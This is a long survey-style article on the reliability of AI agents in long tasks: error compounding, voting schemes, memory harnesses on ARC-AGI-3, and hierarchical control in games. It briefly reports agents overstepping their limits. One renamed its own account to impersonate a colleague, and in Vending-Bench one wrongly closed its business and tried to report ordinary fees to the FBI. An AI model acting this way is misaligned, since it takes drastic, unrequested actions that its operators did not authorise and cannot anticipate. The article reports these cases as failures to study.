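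In METR's data, Zhao found that for the median frontier model, requiring two successes was like making the task about 1.3 times longer in an earlier release and 1.4 times longer in a later one. For all five frontier models in the earlier release, statistical uncertainty was too small to explain the gap from 2. This is evidence against a constant or declining failure rate, but it depends on several assumptions Zhao could not check, such as hard tasks being equally common at every length. In the later release, the result disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed with people. A factor below 2 could also mean that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

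### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues avoided unequal difficulty by making every step the same. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned each common five-letter word a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of these words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. Because the words specified each step and the dictionary contained all the knowledge the model needed, any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

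The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of openly available models, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the attempts to contain an error. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so assuming a constant error rate was too optimistic. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

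Accuracy could have declined because the text grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these effects, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the team inserted more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors still lowered their accuracy.

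Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers. The effect resembles the one Ross and Bagnell described, because an error changes the situation in which the model makes its next choice. The experiment is strong evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the team inserted the earlier errors itself.

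Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. When Qwen3 models used their "thinking" mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for correct answers instead of likely ones. Their reasoning also did not refer back to the earlier answers, and the harness removed the reasoning from previous turns. Telling a model to check its earlier total had mixed results, because the checking used up the context window and introduced new errors.

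Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could complete 2,176 steps and still get the correct sum at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 steps for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the simple model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and adding a list of numbers is easier than most long tasks because a model can add parts of the list in any order.

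### The dispute over long puzzles

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple were more pessimistic in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), where they took reasoning models' failures on puzzles as evidence of a limit on reasoning. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. The models usually solved the small versions, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Giving them the algorithm did not help.

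A small, constant error rate would also produce a sudden collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. With 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 53% of puzzles with six disks (63 moves), 8% with eight disks (255 moves) and about 0.003% with ten disks (1,023 moves). Sinha and colleagues argue that the models had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. That would also explain why giving them the algorithm didn't help.

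*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) offered another explanation, that the models ran out of space for their answers. At its estimate of 10 tokens per move, listing the moves once would take about 2,550 tokens for eight disks, well within the models' limits, and about 330,000 for fifteen. Rewriting the whole list at every step of reasoning, which the paper also considers, would take about 325,000 tokens for eight disks. Output limits can therefore explain failures on the largest puzzles, but they explain failures at around eight disks only if models keep rewriting the list in this way.

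Another puzzle, River Crossing, had a clearer flaw. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that with three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet the Apple team had tested larger groups. When tested only on solvable versions, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs, although they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

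The Apple team then limited its River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Small errors probably don't explain this result, because a model with 99% accuracy per move would complete 11 moves about 90% of the time. The rules of River Crossing probably make each move harder to choose than in the Tower of Hanoi, so failures on it may be better evidence about a model's reasoning.

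### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, if software corrects its errors along the way. The system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each call contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. Because no call includes the full history, earlier text can't distract the model or lead it to repeat old errors.

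For each move, the software collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. Suppose the correct answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative. In any sequence of votes that the correct answer wins, it receives exactly k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping the two answers throughout gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. The vote therefore selects the correct answer with probability

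1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the whole puzzle.

| Lead required, k | Whole puzzle, 99% accuracy per call | Whole puzzle, 99.9% accuracy per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | almost 100% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of k = 3. A vote takes about k/(2p − 1) calls on average, so an accurate model needs little more than three calls per move, or roughly 3.2 million in total. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s · ln s.

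The cost stays low only if the subtasks are small. If each call had to produce m moves in a row, the votes would have to agree on the whole sequence, and the cost for a given lead would be about p^(−(m − 1)) times as high. With 99% accuracy per move (p = 0.99), that is about 2.7 times for sequences of 100 moves and about 23,000 times for 1,000.

Voting fails if the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for short ones, so the software discarded answers longer than 750 tokens, along with badly formatted ones. The first two votes on a move were then both wrong less often, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

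Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting brought only small gains on their running-total task. A likely reason is that their votes all came from the same long history, which could affect them all in the same way, while MAKER starts each call afresh. MAKER also records the new position after every move, which stops a counting error from carrying over.

The method depends on already knowing how to divide the task into steps. People supplied the strategy, the size of each step and a short description of the position that contained everything the model needed. Each step also had one correct answer, and the software could tell when two calls agreed. Deciding when to build a second base in StarCraft II has none of these features. If the model usually prefers the wrong answer, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues therefore distinguish execution from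 *insight*, which includes finding the strategy. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents also voted on how to divide the problem, but they leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this way.

MAKER shows that accumulating errors don't impose a fixed limit on task length. But an ordinary program can also solve the Tower of Hanoi, as the team acknowledges, so the result doesn't show that agents can plan long tasks by themselves.

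### Errors and recovery in realistic tasks

Most long tasks allow some mistakes. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do lasting damage, the failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99, repairing 90% of errors raises the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as making one-tenth as many errors.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) measures how often agents recovered from mistakes in 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and science tasks. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step had been wrong. This clearly conflicts with a model in which all errors are independent and equally likely, but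 it doesn't prove that one error caused the next, because difficult tasks would also produce clusters of errors.

Recovery depended on the task and its feedback. Software agents often failed to recognise a mistake in their reasoning but recovered anyway because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong but got less useful feedback and stayed stuck. When six separate frontier models read whole runs to find the first mistake, the best one identified it in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

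In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace each of 95 failed runs to the origin of its failure. They describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

In the median run, the original fault occurred 18% of the way through. If faults were equally likely at every step and the agents had a reasonable chance of success, the figure should be closer to 50%. Early decisions may therefore be riskier, although long periods of useless activity after a mistake, such as those 81 turns, also lower the percentage by lengthening the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Since the team studied only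 failed runs, these figures don't show how often agents recover.

An uncorrected error can affect a long task without making any later step look wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a missing filter in a database query. Every later calculation may be correct for the data it receives, but the final result is still wrong. Voting on the later calculations would not help, because they all use the same bad data.

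Some agents also fail in a way that a steady error rate doesn't predict. Vending-Bench reports that capable models made a profit in most runs of a simulated vending-machine business, but every model also had runs in which it fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context window filled up.

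## How much of the problem is memory?

Agents can also fail at long tasks because they lose information that they saw or worked out earlier. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games when it had to carry information forward in its own notes, and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves. The difference shows that how context is handled has a large effect, but the two harnesses differ in more than memory.

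### What an ARC-AGI-3 game requires

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games, and people with no prior knowledge of them solved every one. The player gets no instructions and has to try actions, work out what each one does, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A language model receives each screen as text, along with the number of the current level.

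The score is not the share of games a model solves. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, each level earns

(human actions / model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. A model that forgets a rule and has to rediscover it therefore loses points even if it finishes the level. At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. The best model scored 0.37%.

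### The two harnesses

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The harness provides all the information a model needs to solve the game, but the model has to decide what to keep in its notes. Astra's notes were short and precise. One listed the order in which to lengthen and shorten several coloured mechanisms, and another recorded the turn number, its position and the direction it was facing.

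The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long conversations. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses *compaction*, which condenses older parts of the conversation so that the model can continue.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

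| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in their columns and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between the columns ranges from 36 to 81 points. ARC Prize publishes single runs instead of averages, so chance may explain the small differences within the Provider Adapter column, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap this large at all six levels.

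OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. If each screen took 4,000 characters, about 43 screens would fit.

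When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about one-sixth as much output. It no longer had to work out the game again before each move. Astra's results fit this explanation. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter.

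### Why the gap does not isolate memory

Both comparisons change retained reasoning and compaction together, and neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize published separate scores for the two. With no reasoning effort, Astra should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses probably accounts for much of that increase.

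Astra may also make poorer use of the information it does have in the Standard harness, because the conditions there differ from those in its training. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and to continue from a summary when a conversation becomes too long.

Better models can also overcome much of the handicap. In the Standard harness, without the Provider Adapter, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7% on the same non-public games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the effects of a new model and a new harness.

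The Provider Adapter's advantage does not come from hints about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark, but he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. Such knowledge can produce high scores that do not transfer to other games. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

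Memory tools also do not guarantee a good result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May 2026 test of OpenClaw, a harness that gave a model tools for memory and running code. It scored only 5.2% on the public games.

### Five ways to carry information forward

Suppose a villager near the start of a role-playing game tells the agent that a gate opens only at night, and the agent reaches the gate 500 rounds later. Whether the agent still has that information depends on how the harness stores it.

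The simplest method is to keep the full history in the context window. The villager's exact words remain available until the window is full. After that, a harness that drops the oldest messages will remove them, however important they are. The model may overlook them even before the window fills. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models use information less reliably when it is far from the beginning or end of their input.

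A full history also becomes expensive, because the model has to process it again for every decision. If each decision adds s tokens, n decisions require a total input of about

s · n(n + 1)/2.

With 500 tokens per decision and 1,000 decisions, the last prompt contains 500,000 tokens and the whole run uses about 250 million. A fixed prompt of 5,000 tokens would use only 5 million. (Providers charge less for text they have processed recently, which reduces the bill but not the amount of text the model has to attend to.)

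Summarizing the history saves space, but the model or harness usually has to drop details before anyone knows which ones will matter. For example, the summary "The villagers gave some advice" would be accurate but useless, because it omits the advice. Chen and colleagues describe ACON, a compression method whose developers found that ordinary summaries removed details that later steps needed. Another method, Context-Folding, condenses part of the history only after the agent has finished the subtask it belongs to, which should make missing details less likely to matter.

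With written notes, the model selects what to record. Anything it leaves out disappears with the original text, and a mistaken note can remain for the rest of the task. If the agent writes that a gate is broken, it may never try the gate again at night, when it might open. The harness also needs a rule for when to rebuild the prompt from the notes. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an ARC-AGI-3 agent whose prompt is rebuilt only after an action that could change the game, so the agent keeps its recent reasoning while it edits its notes.

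An agent can also store past episodes outside the context window and retrieve them when they are relevant. The villager's words then remain in storage, but they don't help the agent if its search at the gate returns something else. Generative Agents, a 2023 system of simulated characters, ranked memories by recency, importance and relevance. A remark from 500 rounds ago would score low on recency. Chen and colleagues also report a study in which reliability fell as unrelated sessions accumulated, well before the store was full.

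Finally, training can store knowledge in the model's weights, where it takes up no space in the prompt. This works better for general lessons, such as asking villagers about locked gates, than for remembering a single remark. New training can interfere with older knowledge, and knowledge in the weights can become outdated. One compromise, a system called SEAM, leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small additional network on records of successful attempts. That network then writes advice for each new task.

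### A skill library in Slay the Spire 2

To find out which kind of memory helps, researchers can switch one off and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Slay the Spire 2, a turn-based card game. The player chooses a route, fights battles with a deck of cards and adds new cards to the deck. Card choices and lost health can affect battles much later in the run. A typical run requires 67 strategic decisions from the language model, plus about 500 smaller ones that simple rules or a faster model can handle.

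Their agent never receives the full history. For each strategic decision, the software writes a new prompt of about 5,000 tokens with up to five parts: standing instructions, the format of the current decision, relevant game rules, summaries of past runs, and "skills". A skill is a short strategic guide that the software retrieves when the game reaches a certain type of situation. The team tested five versions of the agent at the game's lowest difficulty, mainly using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

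| Version | Wins in 10 games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No skills or past runs, basic prompt | 3 | 70.4 |
| No skills or past runs, full prompt | 4 | 69.6 |
| Skills written by people | 6 | 85.5 |
| Skills filled in from templates | 6 | 83.3 |
| Skills written by people, plus summaries of past runs | 6 | 82.1 |

A win scores 100, and a loss scores less depending on how far the agent got.

With 10 games per version, the difference between 3 wins and 6 is too small to show that skills helped. If skills made no difference and the nine wins fell at random among the 20 games, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. The agent with skills would have needed 9 wins, against 3 without them, to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, the team would need roughly 40 games per version for an 80% chance of detecting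 the difference.

The versions that won 3 and 6 games also had different prompts. The version with the full prompt and no skills won 4 games, so adding the skills was associated with two more wins. Cheng and colleagues describe their result as directional and not statistically decisive.

Access to past runs added no wins at this difficulty. The skills in the best-scoring version came from people, so even a confirmed improvement would show the value of good advice at the right moment more than that of remembering experience. The skills and past runs also transferred poorly to agents based on Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither agent won any of its five games, and the average score rose for Qwen but fell for DeepSeek.

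Cheng and colleagues also ran two open-source agents that resend a growing history with every decision. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost all five of their games. Their prompts grew from about 9,000 tokens to as many as 500,000 in one run. The losses may not be due to the full history, because the agents also differed from the team's own agent in their reasoning settings and in how many actions they took per model call, and one of them often attempted invalid actions. A fair test would add the full history to the team's own agent and change nothing else, but Cheng and colleagues leave that for later work.

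### Replaying past games in StarCraft II

*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from stored experience. Its agent, EpicStar, plays StarCraft II through a text interface that leaves out fine control of units, so the results mainly concern strategy.

EpicStar has two kinds of memory. Its *episodic memory* contains 4,592 entries from five games won by a rule-based program. Each entry records the game time, the situation and the action the program took. EpicStar finds the three entries from the same game time that best match its current situation and normally takes the action from the closest one. Its *working memory* holds four recent observations. The language model periodically uses these to propose new actions, which EpicStar inserts when the recorded games provide no action.

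Wu and Hu compared EpicStar with an earlier agent that summarises recent observations but has no record of past games. Against the game's level 5 opponent, which they consider about as strong as an entry-level human player, EpicStar won 57.5% of games with GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 55% for the earlier agent. With GPT-4 Turbo it won 75%, compared with 60%. EpicStar also used about one-seventh as many tokens. The results for the earlier agent came from its original paper, so the two agents may not have played under the same conditions.

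Wu and Hu then removed parts of EpicStar and tested each version with GPT-4o mini in 40 games per level.

| Version | Wins at level 5 | Wins at level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 67.5% | 30% |
| No new actions proposed from working memory | 60% | 17.5% |
| No prompt connecting the two memories | 65% | 12.5% |

At level 6, the full agent won 12 games and the reduced versions won 7 and 5. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Wu and Hu did not test a version without episodic memory, because they considered it too similar to the earlier agent. Their experiment therefore does not measure how much the stored games contributed.

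The version without new actions relied on the recorded games alone and still won 60% at level 5, so much of EpicStar's strategy probably came from the rule-based program. AlphaStar had also learned much of its strategy by imitation, but it imitated people and stored what it learned in its weights. A record of good games can keep an agent on a sensible course without improving the language model's own planning. Wu and Hu used only GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so their results are weak evidence about the strategic ability of the models of late 2026.

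### Breakdowns in Vending-Bench

Agents can also break down in ways that more memory might not prevent. In Vending-Bench (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. It starts with $500, orders products by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each task is easy, but a full run can use more than 20 million tokens. The model sees only the most recent part of the history, but it can store older information in a notepad or searchable database.

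Some runs failed because the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In others, the agent fell into long loops of irrelevant activity. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed a delivery had arrived, failed to stock the products and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns, because the breakdowns did not correlate with when the context window filled. This result counts against the idea that an agent works well until its window is full and then collapses. But old messages keep dropping out of the window after it first fills, so an agent could forget an order at any later point. To rule out memory more generally, researchers would have to check whether the information an agent needed was still in its prompt when it made the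 mistake.

The agent's mistake about the missing delivery looks more like a failure of judgement than of memory. The agent treated a planned delivery as if it had already happened, and its later messages built on that mistake. Keeping more of the history would also have kept more of the agent's false conclusions in its context, and models without step-by-step reasoning can become less accurate when their context contains their own earlier errors.

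### When the input becomes too long

A longer input can reduce accuracy even when the harness keeps the full history and that history contains no errors, as Sinha and colleagues found in their running-total task. Chen and colleagues call such problems in long searches "context rot". OpenAI lists the effect, which it describes as a slight loss of performance, among the drawbacks of the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which kept the context window nearly full for much of a game.

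The best models of late 2026 still make errors on very long inputs. GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow connections through a large network written out in its prompt. ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも* reports Google's own results for inputs of 256,000 to 1 million tokens. Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.2%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.8%. The prompt contained the whole network, so dropped information cannot explain these errors.

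Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* gives much higher GraphWalks scores of 99.7%, 98.7% and 90.6% for the same models. These may come from shorter inputs, but the newspaper does not state the length. Even if the tests matched, a larger network could be harder to search as well as longer to read, so a lower score might not be due to length alone.

Compaction could therefore help an agent by preserving information that truncation would delete and by giving the model less text to process at each step. Both effects may have contributed to the gains on ARC-AGI-3, so better memory may not explain the whole improvement.

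## Does it help to separate the planner from the controller?

A long task also becomes more manageable if a system has fewer decisions to make. In *hierarchical control*, a planner sets subgoals, such as reaching the next town, and a controller takes the many small steps towards each one. The planner then has less to decide and remember. But in many successful systems, a person or another program had to work out which subgoals were useful.

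### Options

In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave this idea a precise form for reinforcement learning. They called a reusable piece of behaviour an *option*. Three things define it:

- the set of states in which it may start
- the policy that picks actions while it runs
- the probability that it stops in each state it reaches

In a dungeon game, an option called "go to the stairs" could start whenever the player knows where some stairs are. It would follow the shortest path and stop on arrival, or earlier if a monster came into view. A higher-level policy chooses an option, waits until it stops and then chooses the next one.

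If a task takes 1,000 button presses and each option lasts 50 presses, the higher-level policy makes only 20 choices. With four buttons, there are about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences of presses. With four options, there are only about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of options, the same as in the earlier 20-step example.

Options also bring a late reward closer to the decisions that led to it. Suppose an option starts in state s, runs for k steps and stops in state s′. The program can then move its estimate of that option's value in s towards

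r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(s′),

where V(s′) is its current estimate of the discounted reward still to come. In the simplest learning methods, information about a final reward moves back by one decision each time the program repeats the route. It takes about 1,000 repetitions to reach the first of 1,000 button presses, but only about 20 to reach the first of 20 options. The discount on the final reward stays the same, because γᵏ still counts every button press.

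These gains depend on having suitable options. If every option lasts exactly 50 presses, a player who needs to turn after 30 can't do so. Someone also has to write or train the options, which may be as hard as the original task. If the player can see the full state of the game, a policy that decides at every step can in principle play as well as any hierarchical one, though a hierarchy may make good play easier to learn.

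### Why hierarchy helps a learning agent

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated where the benefit comes from, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside, or push a small block to a target. In their best-performing hierarchical method, the higher level chose a target position every 10 steps, and the lower level earned reward for getting closer to it. Hierarchical agents did well, while non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress in 10 million training steps.

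A hierarchical agent might learn more easily because it plans with a few target positions instead of many joint movements, or it might only explore better and so collect more useful experience. To separate these explanations, researchers trained an ordinary agent on data that included 30% from the hierarchical agent's experience. The ordinary agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on three tasks and slightly worse on the corridor task. To match it, the ordinary agent had to add up the rewards from several steps, with three working best, before relying on its own estimate of later rewards.

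The team then tried to keep the exploration without the hierarchy. One method switched at random between an agent that pursued the task's reward and another that walked to random positions. The other switched among five agents that all pursued that reward. In both, the chosen agent usually kept control for several steps. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks, so most of the hierarchy's benefit seems to have come from exploration.

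Staying on one course for a while helps an agent explore farther from where it started. A robot that picks a new random direction at each of 1,000 steps typically ends up √1,000, or about 32, steps from its starting point. If it keeps each direction for 50 steps, it typically ends up 50 × √20, or about 224, steps away. Go-Explore usually repeats its previous button press for the same reason.

Nachum and colleagues tested only hierarchies in which the higher level chose at fixed intervals, on a small set of related tasks. They also chose positions as the agents' subgoals, which suits a walking robot. They did not test whether agents could reuse their skills in new tasks, where hierarchy may help more. Their explanation applies only to agents that learn by exploring. When people write the options by hand, the layers have to help in some other way.

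### Hand-written layers in NetHack

NetHack is a turn-based game in which one character explores a dungeon that is different every time. To win, the player has to complete a quest, descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and escape with it. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and if the character dies, the player has to start again in a new dungeon.

A 2021 NetHack competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, compared hand-written programs with agents that learn. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) reports that AutoAscend's average score was close to five times that of the best neural entry.

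AutoAscend works much like a set of options. It has eleven main strategies for tasks such as exploring, fighting and finding food, and a controller chooses one at each step. The program stops exploring when it detects a monster, and stops fighting when the character needs emergency healing. It also records the levels it has visited, the monsters it has seen and the items it carries.

Some of AutoAscend's rules pay off only much later. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), it stays on the first dungeon level until its character reaches experience level 8. This protects a weak character from dangerous monsters, but Hambro and colleagues suggest that staying near the top also led many of the competition's agents to starve. AutoAscend therefore eats safe, fresh corpses until the character is full, and stored rations if the character gets hungry. If the character is about to faint from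 hunger, it prays, but never twice within 500 turns.

The competition did not compare layered agents with unlayered ones. The best entry with a neural network, from team RAPH, was also layered. Hand-written rules chose among its skills, and the team trained a network only for fighting. AutoAscend was still far ahead, so the quality of the routines probably mattered as well as their arrangement.

AutoAscend was a weak player by human standards. NetHack players consider a score below 2,000 a beginner's, and the average score in a sample of 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million. None of the competition's agents came close to winning. An earlier program, BotHack, had won the game, but *LuckyMera* (2023) reports that it relied mostly on a flaw that the current version no longer has.

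### Teaching AutoAscend's layers to a neural network

In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) tested whether a neural network would play better if it learned AutoAscend's strategies as well as its actions. They recorded about 110,000 games played by AutoAscend, totalling 3.2 billion steps, and labelled each action with the strategy that produced it.

They then trained networks to imitate AutoAscend. The unlayered networks predicted the next action directly. The layered ones first predicted which strategy AutoAscend would use, then passed the situation to a small network that had learned the actions for that strategy. Some versions also learned from playing the game, through reinforcement learning. Each version trained for 48 hours on one GPU.

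| Network and training | Average score without layers | Average score with layers |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, imitation only | 658 | 931 |
| Transformer and LSTM, imitation only | 1,318 | 1,151 |
| LSTM, imitation and reinforcement learning | 1,204 | 1,551 |
| Transformer and LSTM, imitation and reinforcement learning | 1,326 | 1,346 |
| AutoAscend | – | 8,556 |

Adding separate planner and controller layers raised the LSTM's score by 41% with imitation learning alone. Making the LSTM larger without these layers did not improve its score, so size does not explain the gain. But the layers lowered the score of the stronger transformer, and after reinforcement learning they made almost no difference to it. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that the layers help a network that is too weak to fit its training data, and can harm one that already fits the data too closely.

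The best learned agent scored 1,551, a record for a purely neural agent at the time but only 18% of AutoAscend's score. It reached dungeon level 1.09 on average, compared with 3.10 for AutoAscend. The network had learned from AutoAscend's games and strategy labels, so knowing which strategy to use was only a small part of AutoAscend's strength. AutoAscend's code can calculate a route or look up an item exactly, whereas the network had to learn to approximate these routines. A typical recorded game also lasted about 27,500 steps, so an imitator's mistakes had plenty of time to compound.

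More recordings alone seemed unlikely to close the gap, because each increase in the number of games brought a smaller improvement. Reinforcement learning might have done more if the team had also used it to train the part that chose strategies, not just the lower level. These scores are from 2023 and don't show how well the models of late 2026 would play.

### Language models that direct scripted armies

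A language model has already learned about many games from text, so it may be able to choose a strategy without training in the game itself. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduces an environment, TextStarCraft II, to test this. The model receives a written description of its resources, units, buildings, research and any visible enemies. It decides what to build, train or research, and scripts control exactly where buildings go and what units attack.

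This is almost the reverse of OpenAI Five, in which scripts chose the items to buy and a network controlled the fighting. AlphaStar used the same network for strategy and control.

The model is too slow to respond to every change in the game, so the Chain of Summarization method condenses several observations into one summary. The model analyses the summary and proposes several actions, which the software queues and carries out while the game continues.

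Five commercial models each played 20 games against the game's built-in level 5 opponent. GPT-4 Turbo won 12, GPT-3.5 Turbo 11, Gemini Pro 5, GLM-4 4 and Claude 2.1 3. Wu and Hu later compared the two GPT results with EpicStar's. All five models used the same scripts, so the differences must come from their decisions or from chance. Two equally good models would differ by as much as 12 wins to 3 less than 1% of the time, but a gap that large is more likely between the best and worst of five.

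A very simple strategy can also win in this environment. Ma and colleagues trained several small models on records of GPT-3.5 Turbo's games. One with 1.8 billion parameters won 8 of 20 games, and these small models mostly just produced large numbers of Stalkers. Beating this opponent may therefore require little strategic variety if the scripts control the units well enough. Researchers could measure how much the language model adds by giving the same scripts a fixed list of things to build and comparing the results.

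### Separate plans in a Civilization-style game

In strategy games like Civilization, a player develops an empire over hundreds of turns. Cities produce soldiers, settlers and buildings from the same limited resources. An agent that reacts to every approaching army may keep training soldiers and never build the granaries and marketplaces that would make its cities more productive later.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *SAGA* by giving each area of the game its own plan. SAGA plays CivRealm, a test environment built on the open-source game Freeciv. A central planner gives instructions to six controllers, which handle technology, government, diplomacy, cities, civilian units and military units. If an enemy army appears, the planner can change the military plan without changing the cities' building plans.

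The planner and controllers all use the same language model with different prompts. Ordinary code describes the surroundings of each unit and city in short sentences, for example by giving an enemy's distance and direction. The planner starts with a short overview and uses tools to look up more detail. Every six turns, or sooner in an emergency, the system reviews its progress and sets new goals, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns.

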